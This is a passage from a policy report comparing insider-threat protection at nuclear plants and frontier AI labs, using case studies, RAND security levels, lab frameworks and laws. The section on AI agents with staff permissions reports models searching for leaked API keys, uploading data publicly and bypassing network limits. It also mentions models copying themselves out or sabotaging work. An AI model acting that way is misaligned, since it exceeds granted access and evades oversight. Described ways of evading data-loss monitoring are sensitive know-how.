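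At the same illustrative rate, cutting access from 10,000 people to 1,000 reduces the expected number of hostile insiders from ten to one, but the chance of having at least one is still 63 percent. A lab in that position has to plan as if it has a hostile insider. With RAND's benchmark limit of 20 people who can copy the weights, the chance is 2 percent. A lab that meets this limit but lets 1,000 people read its shared code can therefore have a small insider problem for its weights and a large one for its insights.

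The weakest assumption is that employees turn hostile independently of one another. If only 20 people can copy the weights, a recruiter from a foreign intelligence service will concentrate on those 20, and the chance that any given one of them turns hostile will rise above 1 in 1,000. This removes some of the benefit of the shorter list, but probably not all of it, because the recruiter can no longer choose from the other 980 people, some of whom would have been in debt or angry with their managers, and because the lab can watch 20 people more closely than 1,000. Independence can also fail when friends join together or a hostile manager hires others. These links matter most for estimating the chance of two hostile insiders, because two-person controls depend on that chance being low.

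Adding people to the list also increases the risk from outside attackers, who could compromise an employee's account, as Hacktron did. RAND notes that at SL3, steps that reduce the risk from insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

### Reactors have crowds too

Many people work inside the fence at a nuclear reactor, so broad access at AI labs does not by itself rule out the comparison. An American reactor site typically has several hundred permanent employees, and a refuelling outage every 18 to 24 months can bring in about a thousand temporary workers. Not all of them have unescorted access, though much of the outage work would be impractical if most needed an escort.

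Data collected under the drug-testing rules could give a better estimate. The rules, as reproduced by the legal information site FindLaw, require plants to compile their random testing rate and number of tests, with separate figures for applicants, permanent employees and contractors. Dividing a site's random tests in a year by its testing rate should give a fair estimate of how many people are in the program. The separate category for contractors also shows that the NRC regards them as a regular part of the workforce.

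At the illustrative rate, a reactor site where 1,000 people have unescorted access has the same 63 percent chance of having at least one hostile insider as a lab with 1,000 researchers. This is consistent with the design basis threat, which includes an internal threat no matter how good a plant's vetting is.

The two workplaces differ in how much each person's access allows. A reactor's protected area resembles a lab's internal network, which most staff need to enter to do their jobs. The vital areas inside it are more like the place where a lab keeps its model weights. A badge for the protected area alone is of little use to someone who wants to damage the core. At a lab of the kind described in the table, most researchers have the equivalent of a vital-area badge.

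An outage narrows the gap, because it brings many temporary workers close to the reactor. Even then, a saboteur would still have to defeat backup systems designed to cope with failures. AI labs are therefore unusual in the share of their staff who can reach the most valuable assets directly. If RAND is right that most work on weights does not need that kind of access, the share is partly a matter of habit, and labs could reduce it.

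### AI agents with staff permissions

A count of people also leaves out the AI agents that now run with employees' permissions. Plumb notes that coding agents can have broad, persistent access, which makes it important to separate what they can read from what they can change. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in government agencies, a model with authorized access and the ability to take harmful actions poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider's. It accepts that bad behaviour in adversarial tests does not prove that a model will behave the same way in use. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that models can be insider risks without malice, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Some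 evidence also comes from outside staged tests. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) covers six reports in which OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour by its own models, including uploading data publicly and bypassing network limits. In the table, an agent belongs in the row of the employee whose permissions it uses. But agents that run on the same model can't be counted as independent people, because they share its flaws and a trick that works on one may work on all of them. The nuclear criterion about directing others now also applies to junior staff, since an intern with a dozen agents has more helpers than many managers do.

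## What known insider cases at nuclear sites and AI companies show

The access list calculation used an invented rate of hostile insiders. We can't get a better rate from real cases, because nobody knows how many insiders have escaped notice. The cases are more useful for checking three assumptions in the nuclear rules: that insiders may take action themselves as well as pass on information, that more than one may take part, and that a person who passes a background check may still be dangerous. They also show how employers or police discovered the insiders.

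### Sabotage at Koeberg and Doel

Rodney Wilkinson worked at Koeberg, a nuclear power station near Cape Town, while it was under construction. He took plans of the site and gave them to the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting South Africa's apartheid government. The ANC asked him to attack the plant himself, so he got a job there again, smuggled in four limpet mines and set them on his last day in December 1982. The explosions hurt nobody, and they released no radiation because the reactors did not yet hold fuel. They delayed the plant by about eighteen months. The police never caught him. He told his story to the journalist David Beresford, who published it in the Mail & Guardian in 1995. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later granted him amnesty.

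Wilkinson was a passive insider when he handed over the plans and an active one when he set the mines. The American DBT allows for both kinds of help, and the Koeberg case suggests that one person can move from passive to active. The ANC had trained fighters who could have attacked from outside, but it used an employee, so the guards had no attacking force to fight.

In August 2014, somebody drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. The nuclear part of the plant was unharmed, but repairs kept it closed until December and cost more than 100 million euros. Investigators treated the act as deliberate and the work of someone with authorized access, but they have never publicly named a culprit. The operator added cameras and barred staff from entering some areas alone. The saboteur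 was clearly active and probably alone, though without a suspect, whether they acted alone is a guess.

The closest known match to the main DBT scenario, an armed assault with inside help, is the November 2007 raid on Pelindaba, where South Africa stores its weapons-grade uranium. Armed men got through the fence, disabled alarms, reached an emergency control room and shot an employee, but did not reach the uranium. Many observers suspected that an insider had helped, since the intruders seemed to know the alarm system, but no court has convicted anyone.

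### Small thefts at Luch

In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole roughly 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over about five months. The institute expected to lose a small percentage of its material in processing, and he kept his thefts below that margin, so its accounts showed nothing unusual. He told the American television programme *Frontline* in 1996 that he had hoped to earn enough for household goods.

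Luch never noticed the theft. Police arrested Smirnov at a railway station because he was with acquaintances they suspected of stealing batteries, and they found the uranium in his luggage. A court gave him three years' probation.

Smirnov fits the IAEA's description of protracted theft by an active, non-violent insider, and he acted alone. He had worked at Luch for more than twenty years, and a check when he was hired would have found nothing. His circumstances changed when inflation wiped out Russian salaries after the Soviet Union collapsed.

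### Workers who passed their checks

Sharif Mobley, an American from New Jersey, passed the required background checks and worked as a labourer for contractors at several nuclear plants in the eastern United States between 2002 and 2008. He then moved to Yemen, where the authorities detained him in 2010 in a sweep of suspected al-Qaeda members and accused him of killing a guard while trying to escape from a hospital. The plants reported no sign that he had harmed them, and American prosecutors never charged him over his work there.

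Nobody has shown that Mobley did anything at a plant, so he can't be classed as a passive or an active insider, and his case bears only on vetting. Former colleagues told investigators that he had made remarks at work about holy war, but nobody had passed them on in a way that affected his access. A similar case emerged in Belgium during the Doel inquiry. A contractor's technician who had passed a security check and worked in sensitive parts of the site had left in 2012 to fight in Syria. He died there before the sabotage, so he was not the culprit.

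### The patterns Bunn and Sagan found

The American nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected past insider cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases the material had disappeared unnoticed, which they thought also pointed to insiders.

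Several of the guide's ten warnings to managers fit the cases above. Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to assume that background checks solve the problem, that colleagues will read warning signs correctly, or that staff follow the security rules. They also urge managers to take unhappy employees seriously, because a grievance can turn a trusted person into a threat, and addressing it promptly can sometimes prevent that.

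Their warning about conspiracies matters most for the DBT. They wrote that many nuclear security systems plan for only one insider. Yet conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 percent of cases in one database of crimes they cite. In 1998, Russian security services stopped a group of employees at a weapons facility from stealing 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They also describe a 2004 bank robbery in Northern Ireland. The vault needed two managers to open it, so the robbers took both managers' families hostage.

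Bunn and Sagan set out to collect failures, so their cases cannot show how often insider protection works. Many of their examples also come from outside the nuclear industry, such as the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by her own bodyguards. The cases are enough to refute a manager who thinks such failures are impossible.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer mentioned earlier who stole thousands of pages. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, and his job gave him access to the files he took. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the charges in March 2024, alleged that he copied more than 500 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He allegedly changed their format first, so that Google's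 data-loss monitoring missed them. During the same period, a Chinese start-up offered him a post as chief technology officer, and he founded his own company.

According to the indictment, Google's systems flagged him only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. This prompted staff to search the logs of his past activity, where they found the earlier uploads, some of them 19 months old.

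Prosecutors also alleged that Ding let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. The IAEA would class the colleague as an unwitting insider if they thought they were doing a harmless favour. In the announcement, prosecutors accused only Ding.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out part of the verdict in August. The judge acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the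 Chinese government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge upheld the theft conviction and described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing that conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The courts have therefore established that Ding committed theft as an active insider acting alone, but not that a state directed him. The judge had a low opinion of his methods, yet Ding copied files for a year before anyone noticed, which should worry a lab.

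### Three relatives and the processor secrets

A second Google case is only partly about AI because it concerns phone processors, but it is the clearest public allegation of collusion at a technology company. In February 2026 a grand jury charged a Google hardware engineer, her husband and her sister with conspiring to steal trade secrets. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2026), the sister was briefly a Google intern, and the husband worked for another chip company. He applied to Google more than forty times and was never hired, but a messaging channel bearing his first name allegedly received Google's files.

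Google's systems flagged the sister in June 2022 for copying files to a personal drive. She signed a statement that she had deleted everything and had sent nothing to anyone outside the company. Prosecutors say she had already sent more than 35 files to a messaging service. The engineer, who had referred her sister for the job, allegedly kept sending files to the same service until July 2023, when the systems flagged her too. She signed a similar statement, and Google dismissed her that September. By then she had allegedly sent more than 300 files over nearly two years.

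If the allegations are true, Google detected each sister separately and didn't connect them. A control designed to flag individuals may well miss a group, even when the company has a record of how its members are linked. The case also undermines the assumption, used when calculating insider risk from the number of people with access, that people turn hostile independently, because husbands, wives and sisters do not.

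The defendants are entitled to the presumption of innocence, and an indictment gives only the prosecution's version.

### xAI's former engineer and ByteDance's intern

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer who had helped train its Grok models. The company alleged that he copied confidential files shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, that it later discovered the copying in a routine review of security logs, and that he had admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI to preserve the status quo during the case, without deciding whether he was liable.

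xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI. A judge dismissed it because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported. An employee can take files, in other words, without anyone being able to show that a rival gained from them.

Sabotage is rarer in the public record. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models in a research project. It denied rumours that he had disrupted thousands of chips, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, a little over $1 million. If the company's own account is accurate, an intern with ordinary access to a shared training system was able to commit sabotage as defined in the DBT, at a career stage when few employers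 would have looked closely at him.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The most recent case is still before the courts. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The complaint, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), alleges that about 28 September 2026 he hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room where he had no authority to attend meetings. Staff found it about 30 September, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI has fired him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

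Most of the evidence comes from cameras and logs. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports from the FBI's affidavit that office cameras recorded the engineer near the room on ten days in September. About six weeks before the device appeared, he allegedly asked an OpenAI internal AI agent where important meetings took place. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him looking behind the television. Some later reports say he planted the device that day, which cannot be right because staff had already found it.

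It isn't clear what the device recorded. The affidavit said that investigators could not recover any files from its memory card. But in a motion of 25 November, prosecutors said that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings, some with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). If that is true, the device staff found was a late part of a longer effort. OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

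Whether he was working for anyone is also in dispute. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They have not charged him with espionage. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they said he may have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both. His lawyer called the allegations out of character (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

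He has pleaded not guilty. On 24 November a judge who had earlier kept him in jail released him on a $1 million bond. The judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that the defence motion had said prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors have asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing on the request was set for 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

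*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who think the case shows that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. They may be right in general, but prosecutors say Alfozan already lacked permission to be in those meetings. Being in the building was enough, because the alleged target was conversation, which a small device could pick up after he left the room.

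### How the cases compare

| Case | Kind of insider | What exposed it | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koeberg, 1982 | Passive, then active; alone inside, with outside backing | The explosions; he identified himself years later | He admitted it and received amnesty |
| Luch, 1992 | Active, lone | Chance | Conviction |
| Mobley, to 2008 | No act known | Arrest abroad, after he had left the plants | No charge over the plants |
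| Doel 4, 2014 | Active, probably lone | The damage; the culprit is unknown | Deliberate act, unsolved |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | Active, lone, with outside business ties | Monitoring, then news of his company | Theft conviction under appeal; acquittal on espionage |
| Processor secrets, 2021–2023 | Active, colluding | Monitoring | Allegations only |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Active, lone | The company's own inquiry | The company's account only |
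| xAI, 2025 | Active, lone | Monitoring, after he resigned | Allegations in a civil suit |
| Alfozan, 2026 | Active, lone, with outside contacts | Staff found the device; cameras pointed to him | Allegations only; trial pending |

The known cases support the NRC's decision to plan for active insiders. Lone insiders are the most common, but the processor case and the 1998 Russian plot make it hard to defend a plan that assumes only one.

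Several insiders acted close to their departure. Ding downloaded his files shortly before he resigned, xAI says its engineer did much the same, and Wilkinson set his mines on his last day. A lab usually knows when somebody is about to leave, so monitoring departing staff is an easy place to start, though it would not have caught the first year of Ding's copying.

Monitoring plays a much larger part in the AI cases than in the nuclear ones, probably because copying a file on a company system, unlike pocketing uranium, leaves a record. But the conduct in both Google cases went on for well over a year, and when Google did question people, it accepted signed assurances that prosecutors say were false.

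No case in the table came to light through a background check. This does not show that vetting is useless, because the table leaves out applicants whom employers turned away and employees who decided against stealing because they expected to be caught.

### Cases that nobody sees

Passive insiders are especially likely to be missing from the known cases. If 20 people copied files and 20 only talked, and employers caught half of the first group and one in twenty of the second, the public would hear of ten copiers and one talker, and might take talking to be a minor problem. Those rates are invented, but the direction of the error is fairly clear, since a conversation leaves no log. The undercount matters most for algorithmic insights, which people can pass on by talking.

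Employers and prosecutors also influence which cases become public. A company may prefer to dismiss a thief quietly, and prosecutors have reasons to favour cases with a foreign connection. Most of the people accused in the American AI cases were born abroad, whereas Mobley was an American working at American nuclear plants. But a large share of the AI industry's workforce was also born abroad, and nobody has published the figures needed for a fair comparison.

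Most of the AI cases involve documents or code. There is no public case of an employee of a leading lab stealing the weights of its best model. The closest events are leaks by outsiders who had legitimate copies, such as the posting of Meta's LLaMA weights online in 2023, soon after the company began sharing them with researchers. The lack of known thefts by employees may mean that weights are well guarded, that few thieves have the computing power to use them, or that a competent thief has not been caught. These explanations call for different levels of protection, and the cases don't show which is correct.

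## The insiders that AI developers and AI rules say they defend against

The public cases don't settle how dangerous an insider an AI lab should plan for. The NRC decides this for nuclear plants, but no regulator has done so for AI labs. The nearest equivalents are a research institute's scale, the companies' own safety frameworks, a European code, and a handful of American laws and proposals. They differ on which insiders a lab has to stop, and several leave that decision to the lab.

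### RAND's five levels

The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They sorted attackers into five classes, one for each level, by the people, time and money each could put into a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | What that means for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Outside the level |
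| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Outside the level, though the lab logs access to weights |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | A disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | An employee whom such an agency recruits or plants |
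| SL5 | The same agencies' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | The same employee, with far more help |

The insider entries for SL4 and SL5 are an inference, because the study has no separate class for an insider who works for a state. The inference is based on the fact that intelligence agencies recruit employees, and Nevo and colleagues list bribery, extortion and getting a recruit hired among their 38 routes to the weights. An angry engineer and a foreign agent therefore belong to different levels even if they have the same permissions and copy the same file, because the agent has better tools and more patience, and may have an accomplice on staff. The scale also has no class for colluding insiders.

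When RAND publicized the study, it said labs could immediately authorize fewer people to access the weights, set up an insider threat program, and hire outsiders to simulate realistic attackers.

Nobody has replaced the scale, and later work mostly extends it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to algorithmic insights, with 44 attack routes and five "insight security levels" matched to the same attacker classes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into 43 controls that labs could have in place by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, which labs have to plan years ahead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach that level, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

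Labs do not publish their levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If so, most were only starting to defend against their own staff at the time.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic has probably been the most explicit of the large developers about which insiders it doesn't commit to stopping. In May 2025 it activated protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because it could not rule out that its newest model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The security half of ASL-3 protects model weights from theft.

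In its report on the change, Anthropic listed the attackers it planned for, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and "basic insiders". It left out state programs that target the company specifically, "sophisticated insiders", and insiders compromised by a state.

A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. The terms describe permissions, not skill, so a former professional hacker who now works in sales and cannot get access is a basic insider. Read literally, the definitions overlap, because an employee who could request access but never has fits both.

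Nearly everyone in the earlier table of lab roles who could steal weights alone would count as a sophisticated insider. ASL-3 therefore mainly covers theft by the product engineer, the office worker and the intern on an unrelated project, who would first have to break into something.

Anthropic's ASL-3 controls would still hinder the sophisticated insiders that the standard leaves out of scope. An employee needs a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data should slow any large copy. Anthropic also put 5.2 percent of its staff on security work, slightly above RAND's SL3 benchmark, and counted the coercion of employees among the attacks it had considered. Because sophisticated insiders are out of scope, Anthropic did not have to show that these measures would be enough to stop them.

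The exclusion used to be narrower. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic 2026), Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" in October 2024. Its list of planned safeguards at the time included clearance levels for staff, a structured insider threat program and research tools that give no direct access to weights. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, the company amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the change a minor revision.

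### The dispute over the exclusion

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still carries. For weapons, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The harm expected at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards.
2. Large numbers are more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft.
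3. Only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights.
4. So those employees do not change the level of risk much.

ASL-3 also applied to models that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic's concern was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing weights.

Critics on AI safety forums objected to the third step because they thought hundreds of people could have both the opportunity and a motive, including some at other companies whose computers run the models. Whether those people count as insiders is also disputed. Anthropic has not published the number, and the risk depends heavily on it. At the illustrative rate used earlier, the chance that at least one of them is hostile would be 18 percent for 200 people, about nine times the figure for 20.

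The second step also has a weakness, because a single thief could give large numbers of people the model by posting it online. A company can fix a jailbreak, but it can't recall published weights. Anthropic's own ASL-3 report warns that stolen weights would give "persistent and unfettered access", which it calls central to its threat model. That warning is compatible with the changelog's statement, since it concerns how bad a theft would be, but the changelog compares only likelihoods.

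Anthropic's comparison seems plausible. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a released model, while very few people could steal one. That is a good reason to spend more on jailbreaks than on insiders, but a weaker reason to put insiders out of scope, especially as the company was already building controls that would hinder them. The timing also raises the suspicion that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could meet that month, although the only reason given in the changelog is the argument about risk.

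The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later incident in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks of that period, one of those models, among the company's most capable, ran without filters blocking biological content. Nobody took the model weights. Anthropic was right that people can reach an unguarded model without stealing it, but the people who did so were insiders.

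### What Anthropic's policy now contains

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Both parts mention insiders, but in quite different terms.

For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy neither repeats nor withdraws the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, so those protections presumably still don't have to stop them.

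The wider promise applies to models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. For that stage, the company plans an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The system would cover the employees whom ASL-3 left out, but only by monitoring them.

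The industry recommendation for the same stage is much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive. A chief executive is harder to defend against than the insider described in the public text of the nuclear rule, because a chief executive can order the controls switched off. The recommendation covers misuse and unauthorized changes to models as well as theft.

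Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because pausing while other companies went ahead might leave the world less safe. It promises to meet something like them if it has a clear lead, or to match any competitors that meet such standards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

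A small amendment in version 3.4 treats Anthropic's own employees as a possible source of leaks. The company used to share its complete risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now only has to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the material is sensitive enough to need tighter limits as the company grows.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, does not define an insider. For models with "High" capability, it gives examples of security controls, such as layered defences and giving each person only the access they need, and an internal advisory group judges whether the controls are sufficient. OpenAI said separately in June 2025 that it runs an insider-risk program. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework which employees the company thinks it could stop.

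Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, leaves the choice to RAND by matching each dangerous capability with a RAND security level in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Under the framework, a model that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction should have protection in line with SL2, one that could speed up AI research SL3, and one that could automate AI research SL4.

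RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so Google DeepMind's benchmark for weapons-related models does not either, though the framework does not state this. Anthropic's position on such models is similar, but Anthropic wrote its exclusion down and was criticized for it. Google's actual security may well be better than the benchmark, since it is a large company that protected its own secrets long before it had AI models.

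### The European code and California's law

The European Union comes closest to telling AI developers which insiders they must defend against. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately, and companies can show they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

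The code requires signatories to state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders, but signatories may choose how capable those insiders are. A company could copy the exclusion in Anthropic's old footnote into its security goal and still have some insiders on the list, so the code does not clearly forbid that exclusion.

However, the detailed measures make it harder to leave out people with access. They include background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain that access, and on people with similar access to the systems that manage permissions. Anthropic called these people sophisticated. Signatories must also train staff about insider threats, limit how many people can reach weights through an unrestricted interface, and guard against models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage work.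 Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The word "internal" is the act's only reference to insiders. A developer that ignored insiders completely would probably break the law, but one that accurately described a weak insider program probably would not.

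SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mills (2026), *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. A company's choice of which insiders to defend against can therefore bind it until it publishes a new framework and justifies the change. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a document separate from its scaling policy, so a change to the policy does not automatically change what California can enforce.

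### Washington's proposals concern models more than staff

On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should set up: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The first layer is about models that hack or help make weapons. Mascellino mentions no staff vetting or insider program, and a company could apparently satisfy all four layers without either. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

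The two main bills have a similar gap, at least in public summaries. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) does not list employee vetting, though a required risk framework could still cover insiders, as it does in California. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Those rules would address AI systems that escape, a threat closer to the misbehaving agents discussed earlier than to a dishonest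 employee.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on September 18, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release. By Mills's account, the agency would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review covers what a model can do regardless of who uses it, and Mills describes no requirement about who at the company can access the model. The review would also give some government evaluators access.

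An executive order of June 2026 addresses that last problem. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) quotes the order's terms for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, subject to "insider-risk" and other requirements. The quoted terms apply the insider requirements to the government's access but not to the developer's own staff. The full framework may go further, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing it. The NRC also keeps secret the details of the adversary that plants must defend against, but it publishes the legal text that binds them.

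Federal action directly restricted a lab's workforce only once this year, and it did so by nationality. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mills, the department acted because of a reported way around the models' safeguards, and she mentions no suspicion of any employee. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not exclude only foreign nationals at such short notice. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

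Nuclear regulators do not define an insider this way, and the case of Mobley, an American, shows why citizenship is a poor test. The episode also suggests that even a security-conscious lab may be unable to sort its models' users quickly when the government tells it to.

### Who gets to choose the insider

The table compares these documents with the American nuclear rule. Where an answer is missing from a company's framework, the company has made no public promise, but it may still have a defence.

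| Document | Status | Lone insider | Insider helping a state | Colluding insiders | Third-party staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design basis threat | Binding | Included | No distinction by backer | Public wording allows several | Contractors with unescorted access |
| RAND's scale | Voluntary benchmark | From SL3 | From SL4, by inference | No separate class | No separate class |
| Anthropic's ASL-3, 2025 | Voluntary | Only those without access to weight systems | Excluded | No mention | Hosts need equivalent controls |
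| Anthropic's industry recommendations, 2026 | Voluntary; no unilateral commitment | Included, up to the chief executive | State-backed thieves included | No mention | Contractors included |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Voluntary | No definition | No definition | No definition | No definition |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Only where it calls for SL3 or SL4 | Only where it calls for SL4 | Follows RAND | Follows RAND |
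| EU code | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Included | Signatory decides | No mention | Contractors who could reach weights |
| SB 53 | Binding | "Internal parties"; developer decides how | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | None in sponsors' summary | None in sponsors' summary | None in sponsors' summary | None in sponsors' summary |
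| American AI Security Act | Bill | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The column on colluding insiders is the emptiest. None of the AI documents treats two cooperating employees as a distinct type of attacker, although several of the documents rely on a second person's approval, which works only if the two people are not colluding.

A nuclear plant could not have made Anthropic's change. Its managers may think that few employees are capable of sabotage, or that a storm is more likely to cause an accident, but the rule still requires them to defend against an active insider. They can argue about that requirement only before the NRC, as commenters did in 2007. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting an independent trust, and the company publishes the new text by the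 day it takes effect.

The NRC also leaves out attackers who are too strong for a private guard force. Anthropic's test, how much an attacker adds to the risk of catastrophe, is arguably better because it starts from the harm. But Anthropic applies its test to its own insiders, while the NRC is an outside regulator. A company that judges its own insiders has to weigh its staff's convenience against a danger that falls mostly on other people, and it may get the balance wrong without meaning to. Anthropic seems to accept the general point, because its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

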